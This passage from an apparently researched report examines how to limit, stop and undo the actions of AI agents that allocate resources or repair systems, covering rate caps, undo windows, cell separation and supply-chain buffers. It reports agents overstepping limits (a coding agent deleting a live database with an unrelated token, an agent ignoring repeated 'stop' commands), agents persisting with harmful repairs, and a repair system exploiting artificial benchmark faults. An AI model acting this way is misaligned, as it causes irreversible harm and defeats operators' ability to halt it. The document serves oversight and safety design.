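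Many people blamed rogue AI. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin relayed an unnamed technology expert's theory that AI was rewriting code faster than older systems could handle. Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) called this "especially convincing" for the ground stop because the FAA had expanded its SMART tool three days earlier. The timing is poor evidence on its own, since large organisations change their software constantly and almost any failure will follow some change. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five, although that week had brought the most problem reports in a year.

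The organisations gave more ordinary explanations. The FAA blamed its overloaded routers, and Chase blamed a software bug. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that in most cases a system upgrade had gone wrong.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the NSA and bank outages to botched fixes for security flaws that AI had found. The banks and the NSA reportedly told Congress much the same, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The volume of fixes makes this plausible, since Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier. But on this account, the problem was people installing too many changes too quickly, not an agent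 acting without supervision.

The rush to fix flaws explains the Microsoft outage less well. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna says that a July fix introduced the defect, and that the company rolled the fix out over several weeks and ran it for more than three months without trouble. The defect surfaced on 12 November because Teams traffic had moved to the gateway that also served email, nearly 14% of the gateway's servers were out of service, and American demand was at its peak.

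Conventional allocation software then spread the failure by sending the failed servers' traffic to the remaining ones. More than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Microsoft says the outage was unrelated to AI, and its published account supports this, although the company would have an interest in saying so.

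Users noticed the outage immediately, but the diagnosis took longer. The active outage began at 16:20 UTC, and Microsoft took until 19:20 to establish that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The difference matters because engineers can respond to a surge by turning traffic away, but they have to repair and restart failed servers. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they returned, and the active outage lasted almost 24 hours.

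To decide whether an agent caused or spread an overload, a company needs a record of each decision, the data behind it and the version of the software that made it. It can then replay the same hours in a simulation without the agent's decisions. If the overload still happens, something else caused it, but the agent spread it if the simulated overload stays at one site.

### Agents as first responders

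An agent that can investigate an alarm at three in the morning could reduce the delay from hours to minutes. Boris Tane, who founded a company based on this idea, argues that agents should respond first to software faults and page a person only when they can't fix them. His argument appears in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), which also gives the main objection to it.

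Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects agents to repair many incidents successfully. But he predicts that when an incident is too complex for them, they will try a repair that makes things worse, then try again instead of calling for help. When people finally step in, they will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, possibly while the agents are still changing things.

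An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose people end every incident in two hours and the number of affected sites doubles each hour, so each incident reaches four sites. Agents end 90% of incidents in six minutes, before those incidents spread, but make the other 10% last six hours.

| | People respond first | Agents respond first |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 2 hours | 0.7 hours |
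| Average number of sites affected | 4 | about 7.4 |
| Sites affected in the worst incidents | 4 | 64 |

The agents cut the average incident length by about two thirds but nearly double the average damage. They reduce average damage only if the hard incidents last less than about five hours. The example is biased against them because some incidents would also take people longer than two hours. Still, it suggests judging such agents by their worst incidents, and it supports a time limit after which the agent must stop and page someone, even if it expects its next repair to work.

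### When people should take back control

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study this decision with a model in which each incident makes others more likely for a while:

incident rate now = base rate + what each past incident still adds

Suppose the base rate is 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident raises the rate by 0.4 at first, an increase that falls to 0.15 after one hour and 0.05 after two. If incidents happened one and two hours ago, the rate is now 0.3 an hour, three times the base rate. A supervisor would therefore have reason to keep checking even if the latest results look normal.

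Yan and colleagues tested whether this kind of history helps predict errors in two sets of records from language-model agents, one of coding sessions and one of multi-step tasks. The history improved the predictions in both. They call the tests exploratory, partly because their labels for the coding errors are provisional. None of the agents managed stock or crews.

They then trained a program in a simulation to decide when people should be in charge. When the AI started in control and each incident had half its normal effect on later ones, people were in charge 0.9% of the time. This rose to 46.4% at the normal effect and 73.6% at one and a half times normal. When the fixed part of the cost of human work rose from three quarters of its normal level to one and a quarter, people's share of the time fell from 76% to 14%. Raising the cost of each handover tended to leave control with whoever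 had it at the start.

The simulation assumes that human checking weakens the link between incidents, so its results can't be used as evidence of that effect. It also assumes that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly, but supervisors often learn of allocation errors late. Yan and colleagues say that delays may make sustained supervision more valuable, since incidents can accumulate before anyone reacts. Their model covers gradual changes of control but not emergency stops, so it is more useful for deciding when an agent may resume work than when to stop it.

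### Three ways to stop an agent

People need a way to stop an agent that works even if the agent ignores their instructions. Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which people tried to stop an agent or get help from a person and failed. In one, a director at Meta watched a language-model agent delete her emails and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she got to her computer and ended the program. In another, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake, although staff tried to stop it. That case is the closest in the study to crew scheduling, but it dates from 2018, before today's language-model agents.

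An agent that runs on a language model may not stop when someone types "stop", because the command is processed alongside its other instructions, which may conflict with it. Revoking the agent's access to the ordering or booking system prevents further orders or bookings regardless of what the model outputs, but the company then needs another way to allocate resources.

| What replaces the agent | Works best when | Main danger |
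|---|---|---|
| The last allocation, frozen | Demand is steady and the allocation was good | Conditions change, or the frozen allocation is the bad one |
| A fallback | A simple rule is good enough for a few days | It shares the agent's fault, or switching causes a surge |
| People | There are few decisions and each matters a lot | There are too many decisions |

*Freezing* is quickest, but it only buys time:

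time before overload = headroom / growth in load per hour

A hub that can handle 100 parcels a minute and currently handles 80 will reach capacity in four hours if the load grows by five parcels a minute each hour. The company should freeze the last allocation it knows was good. If the detergent warehouse froze its ordering just after the scanner fault, it would keep ordering 800 cases a week.

A *fallback* can adapt to changes in demand, but it needs data the original fault has not corrupted. It should also run on separate equipment, unlike Toyota's backup in 2023. Switching to it can also cause a shock. If an agent has been restocking each of ten warehouses to 700 cases and the fallback restocks them to 1,000, the supplier receives orders for 3,000 extra cases on the first morning, although customers have bought no more than usual. The company can avoid this by starting the fallback at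 the agent's last good target or by switching one warehouse at a time.

*Handing over to people* works only for a small number of decisions. If each decision takes a person two minutes, replacing the freight company's agent would take 80 people working without a break. Staff may also be out of practice if the agent has worked well for months. A more realistic plan is to use the fallback for routine decisions and have people make only the few largest ones.

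### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent can interrupt work the operation needs, such as parts ordering, whose loss halted Toyota's plants. The agent may also be halfway through a change. If it stops after taking a driver off one load but before assigning the driver to another, neither load has a driver, so it should finish or cancel the change before stopping. If every site stops at once, the disruption may be worse than the original fault, as Virginia's grid operators found when the data centres disconnected together.

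A company therefore has to compare the cost of stopping with the likely cost of carrying on. Stopping is worthwhile when:

chance that the agent is at fault × damage per hour if it is > cost per hour of stopping

The faulty agent's errors cost the freight company $2,400 an hour. If a complete halt leaves trucks idle at a cost of $10,000 an hour, halting costs more than the errors, even when everyone is sure the agent is at fault. But if the hourly cost of the errors doubles every hour, it passes $10,000 after just over two hours.

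A good fallback makes the decision much easier. If running it costs only $300 an hour more than running a healthy agent, switching is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 12.5%. The company can then act on an early signal and look for the cause afterwards. At Knight, which lost an average of about $10 million a minute, disconnecting the router would have been worthwhile long before anyone understood what was wrong with it.

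## Limits on an agent's actions and ways to undo them

If a freight company's agent makes mistakes all night, the company loses money until someone stops the agent. Limits on the agent's actions reduce the damage even if nobody has noticed the fault. Each kind of limit checks something different, so each misses different errors.

| Limit | What it checks | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
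| Cap on a single action | The size of each order or move | One order for 800 cases | Many small wrong orders |
| Budget | The total spent or used in a period | A run of large orders | Poor choices within the budget |
| Rate cap | How much changes in a given time | Moving a hub's whole load in minutes | A slow error that lasts for weeks |
| Narrow permissions | Whether the agent may take this kind of action at all | A crew-booking agent deleting the roster | Bad bookings |
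| Human approval | One proposed action, as the reviewer sees it | Scrapping good stock | Errors the reviewer can't see or has no time to find |
| Independent check | Whether the action obeys rules that the agent can't change | Sending parcels to a full hub | Rules nobody wrote, and faulty data that the check shares with the agent |

### Caps on single actions and budgets

A cap of 700 cases per order would have stopped the agent at the detergent warehouse from ordering 800 after the scanner fault. But if the scanner stayed broken, the agent could still order 700 every Monday, twice what customers buy. Such a cap might not have helped Knight Capital, because its router split customers' orders into millions of small ones.

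A budget limits the total an agent can spend through repeated small actions. In the Beer Game simulations, budgets cut one language model's average costs by 41%. But wrong orders can use up the money for the right ones. Suppose a warehouse has $100,000 a month for all its goods, and its agent spends $60,000 in the first week on detergent nobody needs. The agent has kept within its budget, but other shelves will be empty by the end of the month. A separate budget for each product prevents this, though it also stops the agent from moving money to a product that suddenly sells well.

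### How low a rate cap has to be

A rate cap is a hard limit on how much an agent may change in a given time. A faulty agent keeps making changes until someone notices the fault and then stops it, so the most it can add is the cap multiplied by those two delays. The site can absorb this if:

rate cap × (detection delay + time to stop) < headroom

Suppose a dispatch agent is allowed to raise a parcel hub's load by at most 5% of the hub's capacity an hour. If staff take 90 minutes to notice a fault and another 30 to stop the agent, it can add at most 10%, which is safe if the hub has 20% of its capacity free. On an eight-hour night shift with nobody watching, the limit would let the agent add 40%, so the hub would be full after four hours. To prevent this, the company would have to set the limit below 2.5% an hour or install an automatic stop.

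The cap has to apply to the hub, not to each agent, because three agents that can each add 5% an hour can together add 30% in two hours. Percentages can also mislead, because 5% of the capacity of a network with five equal hubs is 25% of the capacity of one hub. Ordinary demand uses headroom too. If it could rise by 3% an hour during the same two hours, a hub with 20% headroom has only 14% to spare for the agents' mistakes.

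Slow deliveries make the rule much stricter. An agent that orders every day for delivery 14 days later can send 14 wrong orders before the first one arrives. If staff notice the error only then and can't cancel the orders, they have to store the excess from all 14. In a warehouse with room for 280 extra cases, the agent's daily order limit would therefore have to be fewer than 20 cases above normal demand.

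Stopping an agent sooner allows a higher cap on how fast it can commit resources. Knight's account had a limit of $2 million, and the faulty router ran for about 45 minutes. Staying within the limit for that long would have required capping the position's growth at about $44,000 a minute. If software had stopped the router within five seconds, the cap could have been as high as $24 million a minute.

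### What a cap costs in an emergency

A cap restricts urgent, correct actions as well as mistakes. Suppose five parcel hubs each handle 80 parcels a minute and have capacity for 100. A fire closes one hub, and the agent needs to move that hub's load to the other four. If the cap lets each hub's load rise by only five parcels a minute every hour, the move takes four hours and about 9,600 parcels are late, although the other hubs had room for them from the start.

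AWS faces the same trade-off with its planned cap on how much capacity a load balancer can remove, because sometimes a whole group of servers really has failed. A company can let a duty manager lift the cap, or it can set a higher cap in advance for emergencies that a second source of data confirms. For example, the agent could move the load at once if the hub reported closed had also scanned no parcels for ten minutes. Without the second source, a false report of a closure would raise the cap when the company needed the lower one.

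### Permissions, approval and independent checks

An agent that can only read data can't make a bad allocation directly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey and interview study, found that teams restrict their agents' autonomy, for example by running them in read-only mode. Read-only mode suits an agent that diagnoses faults or recommends orders. An agent that places orders needs permission to do so, and narrow permissions can't stop it from ordering the wrong amount.

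Human approval can catch such errors, but only for a small share of decisions. The freight company's agent makes 57,600 decisions a day. If one in a thousand is irreversible and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them takes nearly five hours a day. Reviewing one in twenty would take 240 hours a day, and reviewers would probably start approving everything. Reviewers, like automatic monitors, need a data source separate from the agent's.

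*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a design in which a language-model agent plans repairs to a cloud service but can express only seven types of action. Before anything runs, a small program checks each plan's scope, the types of its actions and any conflicts between them. If the program rejects a plan, it returns the reason, and the agent has up to three attempts. A second language-model agent reviews the plans that pass. The design relies on the fixed list of actions and the checking program for safety, so neither agent has to be trusted. But the first agent still chooses among the permitted actions, and it could restart a healthy server at the busiest hour.

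A better interface may not by itself limit the damage agents cause. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot in which agents configured computer networks, ready-made operations made the agents more reliable but did not change how often they harmed other users. The separation between users in the underlying network contained the damage.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

A coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, deleted a live database in nine seconds using a token for managing domain names. The case tests several of these limits at once, although the agent was not an allocation agent in the everyday sense. The account of the deletion comes from Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, as reported by Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

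Crane says the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. He says the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. When he confronted the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Nobody disputes that the agent sent the command, but a language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

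The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that the agent found the token in an unrelated file and that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could delete storage. Railway, the cloud provider, confirms that the token had the broadest of four access levels, which covered everything in the account. In Railway's own report on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which level to choose.

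Railway kept separate backups at another site for disasters. Crane had first reported that the backups were gone along with the data, and early articles such as IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* repeated this, but according to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway's chief executive told Leib that this took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane. If both men's figures are right, most of the disruption came before the right person knew about the problem.

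A token limited to domain names would have blocked the deletion. A confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, which Crane now recommends, would also have blocked it. A rate cap on commands would not have helped, because the deletion took only one command.

Railway already had a way to undo such a deletion, but only for people using its website, where deleted volumes remained recoverable for 48 hours. The agent used the programming interface, which deleted them immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the same delay now applied there. For a delay like this to work, it has to be long enough:

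undo period > detection delay + time to reverse the action

A 48-hour window for undoing deletions is long enough for a live database, because customers notice within minutes that it is gone, but it would be too short for tax records that staff open once a quarter.

### What an agent can undo

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) classifies actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A reversible action can be undone by restoring a saved state, as when a dispatcher restores yesterday's truck schedule before any truck has left. A compensatable action can't be erased, but a later compensating action can make up for it. For example, a warehouse can send back surplus detergent, but it pays for transport twice. Irreversible actions include using up a driver's legal working hours and letting frozen food thaw when it can't be refrozen safely enough to sell.

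An action can become harder to undo over time. A warehouse can cancel an order for free until the supplier packs it, but after that the warehouse may have to pay to return the goods. Fresh fish soon spoils and is no longer worth returning. A company that wants to rely on undoing actions therefore has to know when each option expires and detect errors before then.

Undoing an action also requires knowing whether it happened. Sah and colleagues tested this with two small language models on 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or making a bank transfer. The agents completed 83.5% of runs under normal conditions. The researchers then repeated each run but cut the connection after the other system had carried out the action and before its confirmation arrived. Of the runs that had succeeded before, 46.7% ended correctly with the connection cut. Commercial models showed a similar gap between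 doing a task and recovering from a fault.

When agents simply retried, they duplicated an action in 53.3% of runs. Keeping a log of their own actions only reduced this to 51.7%, because the log could not show whether the other system had acted. Giving each action a number that stays the same on every retry prevented all duplicates on the three services that recognised such numbers. Most services in the test did not recognise them, so duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of runs overall. An ordering agent that loses a confirmation should therefore ask the supplier which orders it has received before sending another or trying to cancel one.

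### STRATUS, a repair system that can undo its changes

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of language-model agents that repair cloud services and undo repairs that make things worse. Two of the agents detect and diagnose faults and can only read data. A third makes changes, and a fourth undoes them. Only one agent can make changes at a time. The system measures the state of the service with a single number:

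severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights, w₁ to w₃, set how much each kind of problem counts. Before a repair, STRATUS saves the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system measures the severity again. It keeps the repair if severity is no higher than before and otherwise undoes the commands in reverse order. In one example, installing a faulty program raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. STRATUS refuses actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

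Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab. The best competing agent solved six.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 |

Retrying was almost useless without undo because each failed repair left the service in a worse state for the next attempt. The full system took almost 14 minutes on average, compared with under four for the best competitor. The extra time could matter during an outage, but the competitor could also make the service worse.

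On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but that result is much weaker. In eight problems, the system took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected programs. Real faults such as a wrong setting or a broken disk would remain after a restart.

STRATUS also faced one problem at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tested language-model repair agents on a changing system where new faults arrived during the run, and they repaired almost none of the faults. None of these agents took more than three actions that reached a fault that was later repaired. STRATUS was not one of them, so the results do not show how it would have done, but they suggest that success on separate problems is a poor guide to continuous work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that evidence for safeguards like undo comes mainly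 from code repositories and test systems.

The guarantee that a repair never leaves things worse depends on two assumptions that often fail outside a data centre. The first is that the system can fully undo a change, which is impossible once a truck has driven to the wrong city. The second is that any harm appears in the severity measure before the system decides whether to keep the change. A wrong order for goods that arrive two weeks later would pass this check, because it would not yet have caused any harm.

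### Simulation and staged release

A company can look for bad decisions before they do any damage. It can run the agent in a simulation, then let it recommend decisions while people or the old system make them. If the recommendations are good, it gives the agent control of one site, then a few, then all of them. If a share q of the agent's decisions are bad, and they occur independently, the chance of at least one in n trial decisions is:

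chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of an agent's decisions are bad, a trial of 100 decisions has a 99.4% chance of including at least one bad one. If only 0.1% are bad, the chance falls to 9.5%, and the company needs about 3,000 decisions for a 95% chance. The freight company's agent makes 3,000 decisions in 75 minutes. An agent that orders one product once a week would take almost two years to make 100, so the company would have to test it on past data or in a simulation.

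The calculation assumes that someone recognises a bad decision. A one-day trial can't reveal harm that arrives after a two-week lead time, however many decisions it includes. A trial at one site also can't reveal overloads that several sites cause together, such as when ten warehouses make the same ordering error and their shared supplier runs out.

Simulations have a similar weakness, since a test with a simulated supplier that never runs out can't show what an agent does in a shortage. Some faults appear only under a rare combination of conditions, like the defect behind Microsoft's email outage of November 2026, which a gradual rollout did not catch. Staged release catches frequent errors before they do much damage, but an agent that has passed every stage still needs a rate cap.

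### Google's cooling controller

The trained controller that cools Google's data centres combines most of these limits in one industrial system. It decides how to run the cooling equipment, including how to share the load between machines. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked when Google first gave it direct control.

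Google introduced its energy-saving system for data centres in stages. From 2016 the system only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out by hand. They found this too much work and asked whether the software could do it alone. In the later version, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The software discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain, then chooses the one that should use the least energy within safety limits set by the operators. The data centre's control system checks the instructions again against its own limits before carrying them out.

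If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also return from AI control to the ordinary cooling rules at any time. The switch is gradual, which avoids a sudden change in the equipment.

Google kept the controller within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that its improvement in cooling efficiency over past performance grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. The design is sensible, but they do not report how often the limits blocked an action, so their account does not show how much each part contributes.

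Data Centre Magazine (January 2026) still described the system as working across Google's data centres. It credited the system with a 40% cut in cooling energy, but that figure is for a programme that began in 2016, so the article is weak evidence of how Google limits the controller today.

The design would be harder to copy in a supply chain. Google's operators had a complete set of older rules that they could return to and knew how to use. A company that builds a new warehouse around its agent may have no such rules unless it writes and tests them. Temperature also responds much faster than stock levels, so mistakes by a controller that acts every five minutes soon show up, while an ordering agent's mistakes may take weeks to appear.

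### Official guidance and the law

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends a similar design for critical infrastructure. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other American agencies and partners in six countries. Operational technology means programmable systems that act on the physical world, such as those that run a power plant or waterworks. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but operators can also apply it to conventional automation.

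It recommends that operators test AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in live operation. They should set safe operating limits, log the AI's decisions under a separate identity, and decide in advance when poor results will trigger a return to non-AI control. They should also limit AI's active control when no person is in the loop, because problems can grow before staff notice them. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

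The guidance recognises that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by linking actions more tightly, but it is voluntary and lets each operator choose the thresholds. That is reasonable, since a water works and a railway have different safety margins, but an operator could follow the guidance and still set a rate cap that lets an agent do too much before a fault is detected. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, finds that existing frameworks give operators limited help with old equipment and with systems that can't stop for testing. It recommends "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions, human approval, isolation from other systems and ways to reverse an action.

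The European Union's binding AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers will have to manage the systems' risks, build in logging, and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

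Even when the duties apply, they will cover fewer allocation agents than the term "critical infrastructure" suggests. An AI system that shuts a valve when water pressure gets too high is a safety component, but one that schedules the water company's repair crews probably isn't, even though a bad schedule could leave a burst main unrepaired for days. A parcel company's dispatch agent would probably fall outside these categories, so the company would be left to set its own limits.

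## Separation, spare capacity and stocks that stop the spread

A company that sets its own limits will sometimes set them too high, and some bad allocations stay within every limit. How far the damage then spreads depends on what the affected site shares with other sites and how much those sites can absorb.

### Dividing an operation into cells

A cell is a part of an operation with its own resources, built so that its failure does not spread to the other parts. A parcel company with 50 depots could divide them into ten cells of five and give each cell its own trucks, drivers and dispatch agent. A faulty agent could then misdirect only the trucks in its own cell. If the cells are equal in size and the failure stays inside one of them, it affects 10% of the operation.

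Separate trucks achieve little if one agent dispatches them all, and separate agents achieve little if the company updates them all on the same night. An update should therefore start in one cell, and the company should wait before going further:

wait between updates > time for a fault to show + time to reverse the update

If a wrong order takes two weeks to show up, updating ten cells one at a time takes more than 18 weeks. Updating one cell, then three, then six takes just over four weeks, but a fault that stays hidden in the first cell will reach three more at once.

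*Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (Amazon Web Services, 2024) recommends dividing a service into cells, each a complete copy of the service that handles a fixed share of the customers. Amazon Web Services has built its own services this way for more than a decade. A simple router program sends each request to the right cell. If 100 requests are spread evenly across ten cells, the failure of one cell leaves 90 requests unaffected. The design also limits the damage from faults that extra servers alone would not contain, such as a request that crashes whichever server handles it.

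The 90% figure was calculated, not measured. Dividing a service into cells doesn't by itself improve average availability, because ten cells have ten times as many failures, each a tenth of the size. AWS expects an improvement because a cell has a fixed maximum size, so engineers can test it at full load and repair it faster. That is plausible, but the guide gives no outage figures from before and after a service moved to cells. The more certain benefit is that fewer faults stop the whole service at once.

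When a cell fails, the company may want the others to take over its work, but AWS warns that it did not design cells for this. Under the threshold for equal hubs, nine cells could absorb the work of a tenth if all ten had been running at 90% of capacity or less. Above that level, an automatic takeover would overload the other nine. If the work itself caused the failure, moving it would also spread the fault to the cells that received it.

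### What separation costs

Suppose a company serves ten groups of customers. Each group's demand has a standard deviation of 10 units, and the company keeps spare capacity of two standard deviations above average demand. If each group has its own separate cell, each cell needs 20 spare units, or 200 in total. If all ten groups share one pool and their demands are independent, low demand in some groups partly offsets high demand in others. The standard deviation of total demand is then 10 × √10, or about 31.6, so the pool needs only about 63 spare units.

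| Number of cells | Share of the operation that one contained failure affects | Spare units needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared pool) | 100% | 63 |
| 2 | 50% | 89 |
| 5 | 20% | 141 |
| 10 | 10% | 200 |

Ten cells also cause more small shortages. If demand follows a normal distribution, the pool runs short about 2% of the time, while at least one of the ten cells runs short about 21% of the time, even though other cells have spare capacity.

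Pooling saves less spare capacity when demands rise together. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two groups, the pool needs 148 spare units, and with a correlation of 1 it needs 200, the same as the separate cells. A company that is busiest around a national holiday would therefore need less extra capacity for separation than the table suggests.

### How much connection is best

Cells could keep some connections to lend each other capacity. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, examined how many connections are best. They simulated two networks of 2,000 sites and dropped units of load on sites at random. Each site had three links within its own network. When a site's load reached its number of links, it sent one unit along each link, which could overload its neighbours.

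Each site then received a link to the other network with probability p. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance that a cascade would hit more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. Beyond that point the chance rose again, because additional links let in more load from the other network and raised the capacity of the sites they joined, which then carried more load.

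The largest cascades across the two networks combined grew with every increase in p, which Brummitt and colleagues attributed mainly to the extra load. When they replaced links within a network with links between networks, without adding capacity, the largest cascades barely grew. A company that connects two cells should therefore keep the added capacity in reserve. If it lets an agent fill that capacity with everyday work, the next failure may be larger than before.

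Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled links that a site needs in order to work at all, rather than links that lend it capacity. Every site in one network depended on a partner in the other, and a site failed if its partner failed or if it lost its connection to the main group in its own network. A single random network needs an average of at least one link per site to hold together, but two dependent networks each need an average of about 2.45.

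If the average site has four links, a single network holds together until it has lost 75% of its sites at random. By the same formulas, two networks that depend on each other collapse after one of them loses about 39%. The collapse comes with little warning, since about 31% of sites still work just before it and almost none work just after. Well-connected hubs make a single network sturdier against random failures, but they don't protect dependent networks in the same way, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected site in the other network.

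Later work challenged both results. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) argued that such models can mislead because they leave out the benefits of connections. They simulated the Polish power grid with a communication network that let a control centre see overloaded lines and cut supply or demand before the lines failed. When the grid lost 5% of its sites at random, closer connection between the two networks kept more customers supplied, even if power cuts could disable parts of the communication network. Connection did harm only when the loss of a communication site immediately shut down its power site. An intermediate level of connection was not best in either case, unlike in Brummitt and colleagues' results.

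The model with realistic power flows is better evidence about grids. It supports letting cells share information and help each other, as long as each cell can still run when the connection fails. However, the simulated control centre always chose the best available action. The simulations did not test a faulty allocation agent, whose commands would travel over the same links just as efficiently.

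### Islands in the European grid

Power grid operators have tried separation at full scale, with conventional automation. Engineers call part of a grid an island when it separates and keeps running by itself.

On 8 January 2021, a fault at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia shifted power onto neighbouring lines and overloaded them, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Breakdown of Continental Europe Synchronous Area started in Croatia*. A line in Serbia disconnected at 14:04:48, and 20 seconds later the continental grid had split in two. The north-western part was left about 6.3 gigawatts short.

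Large customers in France and Italy had agreed in advance to lose power in such an event. Disconnecting them cut demand by about 1.7 gigawatts, and the Nordic and British grids automatically sent almost half a gigawatt more, according to *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* by PSE, the Polish grid operator. Within four minutes, the frequency in the north-west was only about 0.1 hertz from normal. Operators rejoined the two parts of the grid at 15:08. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* reports no major loss of load.

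The power grids of Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of Europe twice. On 24 July 2021, they were separate for about an hour and some customers lost power, according to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022). In the blackout of April 2025, both countries lost all their load. Power Peak Digest puts the losses at 25,638 megawatts in Spain, 5,900 in Portugal and only 7 in France. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

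Separation probably helped to protect France in 2025, but it could not save an island whose voltage was already out of control. A cell likewise needs enough resources of its own and a plan for what to drop. A parcel company could copy the 2021 contracts by offering a lower price to some customers who agree to let their parcels wait a day in an emergency.

### Stock measured in hours

Stock separates two sites in time, because the second can keep working for a while after deliveries from the first stop:

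time to survive = stock / use per hour

To stop a failure from spreading, a stock must last longer than it takes to detect the fault, repair it and get goods moving again. Suppose a factory holds 1,200 brake parts and uses 100 an hour, so it can run for 12 hours without a delivery. An allocation agent sends the next truck to the wrong plant. If staff notice after four hours and need six more to bring in parts, the assembly line keeps running with two hours to spare. If they take seven hours to notice, the line stops for an hour.

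The stock protects the line only if someone notices the missing truck early. If staff find out only when the shelf is empty, the detection delay is 12 hours, and doubling the stock would only double the delay. The alarm should therefore go off when a delivery is missed.

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) defines time to survive as the longest a system can run without loss after one site fails. The measure comes from a three-year project at Ford, which had stopped one of its most profitable product lines worldwide after floods hit a supplier in Thailand in 2011. Simchi-Levi and colleagues calculate it with an optimiser that accounts for stocks and other suppliers across the whole chain. They compare the result with suppliers' estimates of their own recovery times, and these estimates are often too optimistic.

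Many of Ford's suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week. In one analysis of 4,534 supplier sites, 2,773 could fail without reducing Ford's vehicle sales, while the failure of 408 would have a very large effect. The size of the effect was unrelated to how much Ford spent at a site, and one of the hidden risks was a cheap sensor. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that a two-week stoppage at a newly identified high-risk site could cost up to $2.5 billion in revenue. The paper isn't fully consistent, since the first analysis implies that failure would reduce vehicle sales at 1,761 sites, but the paper elsewhere counts 2,600. Its data are disguised, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

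An agent can also order too much, and then the limit is storage space. *Identifying Risk Exposure in a Global Retail Supply Chain* therefore adds a second measure, the time until storage is full:

time until full = free space / (arrivals per day − sales per day)

Extra stock lengthens the time before a warehouse runs out and shortens the time before it fills up. For example, suppose a warehouse has room for 1,000 cases and sells 50 a day. The last column assumes a faulty agent that brings in 150 a day.

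| Cases in stock | Days until empty if deliveries stop | Days until full if the agent over-orders |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 6 |
| 700 | 14 | 3 |

A company that wants to guard against both errors needs both stock and free space, or an alarm that responds within the shorter of the two times.

### Whether spare capacity is waste

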